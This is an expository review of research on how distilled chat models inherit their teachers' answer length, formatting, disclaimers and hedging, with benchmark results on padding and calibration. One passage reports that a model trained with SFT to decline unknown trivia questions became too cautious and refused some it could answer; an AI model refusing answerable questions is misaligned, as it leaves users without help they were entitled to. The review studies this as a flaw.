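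Both students started from the same base model, yet Qwen's student used more than twice as much bold text as Llama's, which is strong evidence that students copy formatting. The evidence that they copy length is much weaker. The two teachers' answers differed in length by only about 1%, so a student of either would have seemed to match its teacher's length.

The teachers' strengths predicted the students' strengths less reliably. Feuer and Hegde checked on six benchmarks whether the better of the two teachers also had the better student. It did on three, no better than chance. Six benchmarks are too few to show that skills don't transfer, but the two teachers were almost tied on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, while their students scored 41.0 and 24.9. Feuer and Hegde conclude that students readily pick up comprehensiveness, clarity and tone, but learn maths or factual knowledge only from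 data chosen for that purpose. Blending several teachers' answers worked no better than the average of using each teacher's answers alone.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained reasoning models on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The students reasoned for about as long as their own teachers, and their final answers were similar in length to their teachers' too. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. That student's reasoning had a median length of 4,109 tokens, while a student trained on GLM-5.2's answers did about as well with a median of 2,936.

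Some teachers have little effect on length. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) compares 12 pairings of teacher and student. After SFT, response lengths stayed largely stable when the teacher and student shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), but usually increased when they used different ones. With a closed commercial model as the teacher, one student's benchmark performance fell almost to zero as its response length drifted. Lengths may have stayed stable because teachers that shared a tokenizer with their students already wrote more like them, rather than because of the tokenizer itself.

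Style can convey information that the training answers don't state. In a 2026 experiment, researchers collected chat models' answers to everyday prompts and removed any example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then tuned open models on 1,000 of the remaining answers and asked the tuned models who they were. The 32B base version of Olmo 3 called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human-written answers and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. This is probably because pretraining data now includes a lot of chatbot text, from which the model had already learned to associate that style with the name Claude.

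To test whether style was responsible, the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in clipped "caveman" English and trained three other models on them. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two models and more than half in the third. The transfer also varied by teacher, and answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 had little effect on Olmo. Each result comes from a single training run with 22 questions. A student model might similarly adopt a chatbot's usual answer length because it recognises the chatbot's style, but the experiment didn't measure length.

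### Reasoning traces in ordinary chat

Models that reason at length have made a new kind of long synthetic answer common. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on Mistral's family of small models, describes an attempt to improve the chat versions by adding long reasoning traces to their SFT data. As the developers added more traces, the models did better on science and maths benchmarks, but their answers also began to include excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking.

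In one example, the model's answer to a short maths problem starts with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem" and keeps breaking off with "Wait". The developers considered this unnatural in a general chat model. They had paired the traces with special system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which could in principle have taught the model to write this way only in certain settings, but this seems to have failed.

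Ordinary SFT caused a worse problem in their 3B reasoning model, which became wordy and repetitive and sometimes never finished its answers, even though the developers had removed traces with excessive repetition from the data. They reduced the verbosity by switching to logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than just the token in the text. One possible reason this helped is that a written answer shows only that the teacher continued at a given point, while the probabilities also show how likely it was to stop. The developers didn't test this explanation or publish length figures for the comparison.

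Training on long reasoning can still improve accuracy, though not in every model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compares models of the same family and size with and without this training. The version of Phi-4 with the training used 16 times as many tokens on easy problems and scored 6.7 points lower. The smaller Phi-4-mini used 10.9 times as many tokens with the training, but its accuracy was 15 points higher.

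In *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on 922 worked solutions to questions about long documents. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 36.9 to 43.1 at low reasoning effort, and its outputs became significantly longer. Training on the same questions with only the final answers lowered the score to 30.2. The researchers removed the documents as well as the reasoning, so the drop may not be due to the missing reasoning alone. Still, it is a reason to be careful about shortening training answers that include the working.

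### The longest training answer as a limit

A student can also learn to stop too soon. In 2024, Bai and colleagues asked eight chat models for articles of up to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000, although many could read inputs of 100,000 tokens. To find out why, they made three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples and trained GLM-4-9B on each:

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
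| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third sets differ by about 3,400 answers, less than 2% of the examples, yet the longest output doubled. Pretraining had exposed the model to much longer texts, but every answer in the 500-word set ends by word 500, so the student learns to usually stop by then, even when a user asks for 4,000 words. Models trained on a chat model's answers pick up its length limits in the same way.

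To get past the limit, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each long text and then write it a paragraph at a time. Adding 6,000 of these texts to the training data extended the longest outputs to between 10,000 and 20,000 words, and GPT-4o's average rating of answer quality rose from 77.1 to 82.3. The researchers also tried 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, with instructions that a model had written to fit them, but on requests for more than 4,000 words the resulting model had a length score of zero, the same as with no long texts. The researchers blame messy source texts and instructions unlike those of real users. The longest training answer seems to set an upper limit on length, but a model trained on it won't necessarily write that much.

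This limit was still common a year later. According to *WritingBench* (2025), most of the models it tested wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens.

### Changing the data to control length

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that take images as input, describes data curation as a rarely used way to control response length. The evidence for it is promising but comes mostly from small experiments, few of which measure accuracy well.

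Rewriting the training answers gave the most encouraging result for accuracy. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* used GPT-4 to shorten LIMA's answers, removing redundant detail but leaving code and summaries alone. GPT-4 rated the Llama-2-7B model trained on the short versions as more factual and more helpful than the one trained on the originals, but less thorough. Four human experts also found that its answers contained invented facts less often. But the short versions didn't supply missing knowledge. When asked which bears are extinct, the model trained on them included the polar bear. A model with more knowledge also has fewer gaps to fill with invented facts, so the gain might be smaller with a current model.

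Two newer methods are designed to keep the teacher's skill without its style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, the teacher writes the parts of each training answer that require skill, the student writes the stylistic parts, and trained predictors determine where each should stop. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* uses the teacher's reasoning as extra context while the student writes its own answer, so the student never has to reproduce the teacher's text. Response lengths stayed fairly stable in all 12 pairings.

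Filtering long answers out of the training data limits the length of a model's outputs. When Bai and colleagues removed all answers over 500 words, the longest outputs were a third as long as with a 2,000-word limit. But the filter discarded 28% of the examples and left the model unable to write a long text on request. They measured only length, so the experiment provides no evidence about accuracy.

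Adding short answers should be a milder fix than removing long ones, because it gives the student model examples of when to stop while keeping the long answers. The few-word answers that Gudibande and colleagues collected from ChatGPT improved scores on questions of the same kind, but those models were trained only on such answers. A better test would add short answers to a large chat dataset, then measure accuracy and the length of replies to ordinary questions.

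A developer can also put the desired length in the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, examined the 6,000 long answers from *LongWriter* and found that 71% of the prompts stated no length. Others stated one that the answer ignored, such as a request for 50,000 words with an answer of about 16,000. They kept the 666 examples whose answers came close to a stated length and used them to tune Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with the same tests as Bai and colleagues:

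| Training data | Length score | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| All 6,000 long answers and 6,000 chat examples | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| All 6,000 long answers and 180,000 chat examples | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 selected answers | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 selected answers and about 13,000 chat examples | 75.6 | 83.4 |

Training on the selected examples improved the model's ability to follow length requests much more than training on the full set did, and it reduced quality less. With GLM-4-9B-Chat, the last recipe raised the length score from 52.8 to 77.4 and lowered quality by only half a point. GPT-4o judged quality on six criteria, one of which was accuracy, so a small fall in accuracy could go unnoticed.

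Half of the test prompts asked for 1,550 words or more, and most of the improvement probably came from writing longer answers. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to follow a length request, but not that its ordinary answers will become shorter. Stating the length in the prompts of long training answers might also keep the student model from learning that length as its default, but Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

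Users can shorten answers without retraining the model, though this sometimes lowers accuracy. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combines an instruction to be concise with a rule for stopping early, which reduced output by 47.6%. An earlier version of the rule often cut answers off mid-sentence, so the researchers added a check that the answer was complete. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, telling reasoning models to answer in as few tokens as possible cut their output by 38% to 63% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Even with that instruction, the reasoning models used tokens less efficiently than matching models without the long-reasoning training.

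## How copied answers teach hedging

A student model can copy its teacher's cautious phrases as easily as its headings and summaries, but using them well is harder. A model should write "probably" only when it has some reason for doubt, and a student is often uncertain about different things than its teacher.

### Four kinds of hedge

People who complain about hedging in chatbots may mean any of four habits:

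| Kind | Example | What would justify it | Can the student see this in the prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty words | "It was probably 1962" | The model's own doubt | Mostly not |
| Stock disclaimer | "As an AI language model, I don't have personal experiences" | A question that treats the model as a person | Yes |
| Refusal to take a side | "There are good arguments on both sides" | A dispute about values, or evenly balanced evidence | Partly |
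| Referral | "Consult a doctor" | A risk that a professional could reduce | Usually |

The last column affects how well a student can learn each habit, because SFT gives it only prompts and answers. A question about chest pain looks medical to both models, so if the teacher recommends a doctor whenever someone mentions chest pain, the student can learn that rule exactly. It can also learn to recommend one for a paper cut if the teacher does. Copying referrals therefore mostly passes on the teacher's policy, good or bad, but the student can copy uncertainty words perfectly and still lose their meaning.

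### The mismatch between teacher and student

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an early version of this argument for models that imitate people. If a person has more information about a subject than the model does, the person will rarely need to ask questions about it. A model trained to imitate that person will ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. It will guess the missing information and act as confidently as if the guesses were known facts. If the model has more information than the person, it will ask for information it doesn't need.

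The same reasoning applies to hedges. Suppose the teacher hedges its answer to question $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and let $z$ be everything about the question that the student can make use of. The SFT loss is lowest when the student hedges with probability

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid z]$$

This is the teacher's average hedging rate over all the questions that look alike to the student. If the teacher hedges more about obscure people and the student can recognise them, the student will learn to hedge more about them too. If nothing in $z$ is related to the teacher's doubts, the student will hedge all its answers at the teacher's overall rate.

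An invented example shows what that extreme case would look like. The teacher hedges 20% of its answers. The student copies this rate at random, and 40% of its own answers are wrong. Out of 100 answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong | 8 | 32 |

12% of the student's answers are right but hedged, and 32% are wrong but unhedged. The student is wrong 40% of the time whether it hedges or not, so its hedges are uninformative. Suppose the teacher hedged 20 of 100 answers, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Its unhedged answers were then wrong 2.5% of the time. The student's are wrong 16 times as often, which would mislead a reader who had learned to trust the teacher's unhedged answers.

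Placing the hedges better would solve only part of the problem. Even if all 20 of the student's hedges fell on wrong answers, another 20 wrong answers would have no hedge, because the student has copied a hedging rate that suits a more knowledgeable model.

The argument therefore explains misplaced hedges better than excessive ones. Teachers are usually stronger than their students, so a teacher that hedged only when it was uncertain would produce a student that hedges too little. A student that hedges too much has usually learned from a teacher that hedged for some other reason, such as preference tuning that rewarded vague answers.

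### Examples the student doesn't know

In practice, teachers and students often find the same subjects difficult, so a student's hedges should rarely be completely random. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how much this matters. They first estimated what the base model Llama-2-7B knew by sampling 12 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The more of the 12 it got wrong, the more unfamiliar they considered the question.

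They then tuned the model on three versions of the training data. In the first, every question had its correct answer. In the second, "I don't know" replaced the correct answers to unfamiliar questions. The third had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity.

All the models trained on correct answers to familiar questions could answer familiar test questions when they attempted an answer. As questions became less familiar, the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often. The model whose "I don't know" labels were placed arbitrarily also said it, but equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. This result from a real model is close to the invented example above.

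Kang and colleagues explain the results by what they call an intelligent "blind guess". When the base model has no useful knowledge about a training example, it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such examples have. The best guess is

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the training answer to example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. For SFT, the solution is simply the mixture of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. The researchers' hypothesis is that the model falls back on this mixture whenever it meets an unfamiliar question.

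A test with multiple-choice questions from MMLU supports this. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the tuned model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions moved towards an even spread. The letters have no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned them as a default for questions it couldn't answer.

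How a student model answers unfamiliar questions depends mainly on the training answers to questions that were also unfamiliar to it. A strong teacher can answer many of these correctly and does so without hedging, which trains the student not to hedge even when it can't answer correctly. If the teacher hedges on the same questions, the student can learn to hedge usefully.

Longer answers showed a similar problem. Kang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. As the subjects became more obscure, the SFT model kept giving about as much detail, but more of it was false. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, it described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. Only 47% of the claims in its biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true.

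The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the model more factual, with a reward model to estimate how true each answer was. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama-2-7B itself, using the same prompts and automatic fact-checker. The GPT-3.5 version greatly overestimated the truth of answers on unfamiliar subjects, probably because many of its training answers were correct in ways that Llama couldn't recognise. The version trained on Llama's own answers didn't have this problem, and with it the share of true facts rose to 64% for biographies and 80% for plots, compared with 53% and 54% for the GPT-3.5 version. Data from a more knowledgeable model can evidently mislead a weaker one even when a fact-checker labels every example.

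### Disclaimers in the training data

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct report of a student model picking up a chat model's disclaimers. It describes tuning Mistral-7B on all 1.47 million dialogues in UltraChat, which GPT-3.5 had written. The resulting model tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?" The phrase makes sense as a reply to a question about the model's childhood, but the student seems to have learned it as a general way to begin.

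Tunstall and colleagues cut UltraChat to about 200,000 dialogues, using filters that removed answers with these disclaimers and favoured helpful ones, and corrected its capitalisation. They didn't report how common the disclaimers were in UltraChat, or how often the model used them before and after filtering. They also removed about 86% of the data for several reasons at once, so their account is good evidence that the problem occurred but can't show how much the disclaimers contributed.

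Developers still have to screen synthetic data for AI disclaimers. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for finding simulated user messages in which the generating model writes as an AI instead of as the user, with phrases such as "As an AI language model". The prompt has to make an exception for users who mention such phrases to complain about them. Training usually masks users' messages, so disclaimers there would not teach the student model to write them, but the example shows how easily they get into text where they don't belong.

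Fine-tuning for another purpose can also change how many disclaimers a model writes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to have a warmer tone and searched their answers for phrases such as "as an AI", "I cannot" and "I do not have". In about 14,000 answers to medical questions, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 633 matches, the warm version had 50, and a version tuned for a cold tone had 710. But on trivia questions the warm Llama's count rose from 18 to 80, and the warm version of Mistral Small had more matches than the original on all four test sets. Tuning for tone therefore affects how often these phrases appear, but not in a consistent direction. The search also counts outright refusals, so some of the changes may have little to do with disclaimers.

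None of this evidence comes from a controlled test of ordinary chat data. Such a test would tune the same base model on two copies of one teacher's answers to one set of prompts, identical except that one has the hedges removed. It would then count the hedges in both models' answers and check whether they appeared in the incorrect answers. No published experiment seems to have run this test for any of the four kinds of hedge. Kang and colleagues show that SFT answers can determine when a model says "I don't know", but they wrote those SFT answers themselves. For refusals to take a side and for referrals, the case that SFT data is responsible rests mostly on analogy with other copied habits.

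### Whether models hedge more than people

It is also uncertain whether chat models hedge too much. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner in a chat window argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek v3) or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading. Human partners used hedging terms such as "maybe" and "probably" roughly 40% more often than the models, which used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. These emphatic words helped explain why Claude was more persuasive, but hedging did not.

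This is evidence against the idea that models always hedge more than people. It is weaker evidence of how models answer ordinary questions, because the researchers told them to persuade, and few people would hedge much with those instructions. The word list is also broad and includes "about", "should" and "would".

The 40% figure is a rate per word, and Claude wrote about 70 words in an average chat while the human persuaders wrote 14. At those lengths, someone talking to Claude would have read three or four times as many hedges as someone talking to a person. A wordy model can seem to hedge a lot even if few of its words are hedges.

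In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) found the opposite pattern in 75 essays by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in these essays as in human writing. Bakhshi uses this term for phrases that sound uncertain without identifying what is in doubt, such as general remarks on how complex an issue is. Bakhshi separates them from hedges that tie a claim to its evidence or limit its scope, as in "some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" a certain kind of memory.

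But Bakhshi's prompts told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human essays came from magazines and websites, and their authors had no such instructions. In both studies, the instructions pushed the models towards the result the researchers found. A fair comparison would give people and models the same neutral request.

On short factual questions, the more common failing is too little hedging. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, searched Llama-2-7B-chat's answers for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" and found very few, although the model got many of the questions wrong. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, cite earlier work in which models tended to answer decisively, with little hedging language. A model could easily hedge needlessly in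 essays and still hedge too little on factual questions, and preference tuning, rather than SFT, could cause either fault.

### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

Whether hedges carry information matters more to a reader than how many there are. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* Their test was lenient because it allowed a model to use "perhaps" differently from people. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn that, and the word would be useful.

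To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured what share of them did not contradict it. For each hedge, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it. They did this for 13 models on 11 datasets, with a prompt that told the models to mark uncertainty where they had any. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own. These are the results for some of the models:

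| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Agreement in ranking | Same, leaving out unhedged sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The errors measure how far a hedge's average confidence was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. An error of 0.22 means that if "probably" went with 80% confidence in one task, it might easily go with 58% in another. The agreement figures are correlations that measure how well the ranking of hedges by confidence held from task to task.

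For most of these models, the order was fairly stable only if the ranking included unhedged sentences. So whether a model hedges seems informative, but its choice between "likely" and "possibly" is much less so. These hedges are still more informative than the randomly copied ones in the invented example. However, the models were asked to express doubt, and their unprompted hedges could be less informative.

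Some newer models had smaller errors, but this may be less impressive than it looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were 0.08 on the same task and 0.12 on others, but within a task its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. If a model is about 90% confident whatever it writes, its confidence is easy to predict from any word.

Models can also have trouble putting a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and described the uncertainty of the prediction in the same way. They usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but they often chose a weaker phrase for a higher number. They were also much worse at describing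 uncertainty than likelihood.

Supplying the summary statistics directly didn't solve this, so the difficulty wasn't only in computing them from the 100 predictions. Better access to its own confidence might therefore not be enough for a model to hedge well. The model may also need training examples that connect levels of confidence with particular words.

### Padding as a sign of doubt

Long answers may themselves be a kind of hedge. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions with correct answers of about three words or fewer, and told them to reply as concisely as possible. Counting any response of more than three tokens as verbose, they found that GPT-4 was verbose 50.4% of the time, Mistral-7B 74.2% and Llama-3-70B 13.6%.

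Zhang and colleagues found five patterns in a sample of verbose responses that were not fully correct: vague answers, lists of several possible answers, repetition of the question, unnecessary detail and unnecessary formatting. One model, asked for the size of a dataset, answered "It is very large". Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour verbosity compensation, and people sometimes do the same in an oral exam.

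On all five datasets, models were more uncertain when their responses were verbose. Verbose responses were also less accurate. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, they contained 27.6 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording than concise ones. That measure favours long responses, which have more chances to include the right words, so the real gap may be larger.

The three-token limit is strict enough to count "Pistacia has more species" as verbose, and many of the answers it flags are failures to follow the instruction. The link with uncertainty is also only a correlation, since hard questions could separately make a model less certain and wordier.

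Still, the result suggests that copying their teachers may not be the only reason students pad their answers. A student that copied padding at random would pad its right and wrong answers equally. These models padded more when they were unsure, so the extra words carried some information, though a reader would have trouble using it. If uncertainty is part of the cause, shortening the training answers might remove the padding but leave the model with no way to express its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues instead passed verbose responses on to a stronger model. With GPT-4 as the backup, the share of verbose responses on Qasper fell from 63.8% for Mistral alone to 16.2%.

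### Training a model to express its own doubt

The mismatch argument suggests that hedges in the training data should be based on the student's knowledge. Cheng and colleagues did this for refusals. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to each of a set of TriviaQA questions. If all ten were right, they used one of the model's correct replies as the training answer. Otherwise, they used a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. After training, the model correctly answered a question it knew or declined one it didn't in up to 79% of test cases.

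With SFT alone, the model became too cautious and declined some questions it could answer. DPO reduced this problem. The researchers marked the model's correct answer as better than a refusal when it knew the answer, and a refusal as better than a wrong answer when it didn't. The main figure depends on a strict standard, since a question the model got right nine times out of ten counted as unknown. Many users would rather have that answer, marked as probable, than a refusal.

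Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to give such graded answers in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, also begins with ten sampled answers to each question. The confidence in one answer is the share of the others that don't contradict it. A table based on research into how people understand words for likelihood converts this number into a phrase, from "impossible" below 10%, through "possible" at around 50%, to "certain" above 90%. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model then trains on the result with ordinary SFT. The training data doesn't show which answers are correct.

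They score each claim with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which compares the confidence $C$ behind the claim with its decisiveness $D$, or how certain it sounds to a reader:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

If a model states flatly that someone directed a film, $D$ is 1. If only 30% of its other answers agree, $C$ is 0.3 and the claim scores 0.3. With "it is unlikely that", $D$ would be about 0.25 and the score 0.95. The researchers sort answers into ten bands by confidence and average the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 overall, because it does well in the high bands and badly in the low ones. These are the scores on PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions:

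| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge woven into the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Asking for hedges helped only a little, while training on about 5,700 questions helped a lot. The 13B model improved by similar amounts on two other sets of questions. This is the best evidence that SFT can teach useful hedging and that imitation doesn't have to produce poor hedging. The model learned from its own answers, so its hedges reflected its own uncertainty.

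Training lowered the 13B model's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 points compared with the original model given an ordinary prompt. Compared with the original model asked to express uncertainty, the loss was 1.8 to 6.9 points. Part of that larger loss may come from the scoring, which accepts any response that contains the right answer and so favors responses that mention several answers.

The trained answers can also be strange to read. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original 13B model named Bruce Beresford, while the trained one replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. On PopQA, the trained model labeled 54% of its answers impossible or almost impossible. It got only about 22% of the questions right, so this much doubt was reasonable, but "impossible" is the wrong word, because if ten attempts produce ten different names, each of them could be right. "I don't know, but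 one guess is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer and more accurate.

Eikema and colleagues measure confidence by how consistently a model gives the same answer. They acknowledge that a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will therefore learn to call it certain. Their method matches a model's wording to its confidence, but making its answers correct requires other training.

They tested only short factual questions, where an answer nearly always makes a single claim. The 120-word answer about freezing rice makes perhaps ten claims, from the type of container to the safety of reheating. A model would have to estimate its confidence in each one separately, and a developer would have to decide which doubts are worth telling the reader about.

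## Wordiness in deployed models and the part played by preference tuning

Most assistants go through preference tuning after SFT, so copying a wordy teacher is only one way they could have become long-winded. Tests of released models show how much they pad and on which prompts, but not which stage is responsible. To find that out, researchers have to study the reward models that guide preference tuning, or models whose developers published a version from each stage.

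### YapBench

An answer is padded only if a shorter one would have been enough, so Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, used prompts with a known short answer. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts: 60 with almost no content (such as "help", "42" or a row of dots), 126 factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" that answer is "George Orwell", and for the dots it is "Could you clarify your question?"

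The excess length of model $M$'s answer to prompt $i$ is

$$\mathrm{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\, L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

where $L_i(M)$ is the length of the model's answer in characters and $B_i$ is the length of the short one. Formatting symbols and separately reported reasoning don't count. If the short answer is "0" and the model writes 147 characters about the freezing point of water, the score is 146. The researchers took the median for each kind of prompt, so that a few enormous answers would have little effect, and averaged the three medians. These are the results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

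| Model | Near-empty prompts | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 621 | 165 | 21 | 269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

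The full list has 76 entries, with some models listed twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Borisov and colleagues describe the spread as an order of magnitude. The longest entry is 63 times the shortest, but the factor falls to 12 without the three shortest and the four longest. The median is about 274 unnecessary characters, or roughly 45 words.

Different models pad their answers to different kinds of prompts. GPT-4o was brief on factual questions but added nearly 400 characters to a line of code, while OLMo 2 padded mainly when the prompt was nearly empty. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the prompt "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added headings, sample output and several variants when asked for the Git command that shows the status of a project. DeepSeek V3.2 praised the question "Who discovered penicillin?" before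 giving a short history of the drug.

Some of this extra text is useful. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place with little rain or snow. Without the explanation, many people would think the answer was wrong. YapBench counts the explanation as excess, so its scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how much text is worthless. The benchmark also doesn't check whether the answers are right.

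GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least wordy model on the list, dates from 2023. Borisov and colleagues report a mild upward trend in excess length with release date, but the correlation is 0.21 over 57 models, which could easily be chance. Developers can also reduce wordiness quickly. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, two releases of the same Chinese model family, the average fell from 1,427 characters to 66.

### Stock phrases

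*The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines formulaic phrases rather than excess length. The April version describes 160,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Its index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of answers that contain a stock phrase, the amount of flattery, repetition and the narrowness of vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, 0.295. "It's important to note" was among the most frequent English phrases. The phrases were common in emotional support and rare in translation and coding, and their rate roughly doubled over 20 turns of conversation.

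These figures may be unreliable. By October, the paper had become a review of other evidence. That version does not give the models a common score, and it replaces the index with a proposed way of measuring tics. The April version is also inconsistent. In its text, Claude has the lowest flattery score, but in its table, DeepSeek's is lower.

The index also penalises answers for being long. If a model writes a stock phrase once every 500 words on average, a 100-word answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 400-word answer has a 55% chance. The October version recommends adjusting for length and separately counting the cases where a phrase is unnecessary. The separate count matters for hedges, because "it's important to note" sometimes introduces a point that needs emphasis.

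### Larger models and brief answers

Padding may also make answers less accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Large models usually did better, but on 115 problems the small ones led by more than five points. Hakim then reran these 115 on four larger and three smaller models, with instructions to be brief. The larger models' median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

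Hakim concludes that wordiness causes large models to make errors. The 26-point gain is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly. Almost any change of prompt would probably have raised some of their scores towards normal, and the experiment has no control prompt that changes the wording without asking for brevity.

The brief prompts changed more than length. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt ended with "Answer:", while the brief one asked for the letter of the answer and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so part of the gain may have come from the program finding a letter in more answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even the ordinary prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap between large and small models didn't shrink.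 Hakim attributes this to the need for elaboration on BoolQ, where the reader has to combine sentences from a passage.

The school maths problems are better evidence, since neither prompt specified a format for the answer. On these, the smaller models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7. But only 13 of the 115 problems are school maths, and a 512-token limit may have cut off some longer solutions. Wordiness may well cause errors in large models, but this experiment doesn't show how many.

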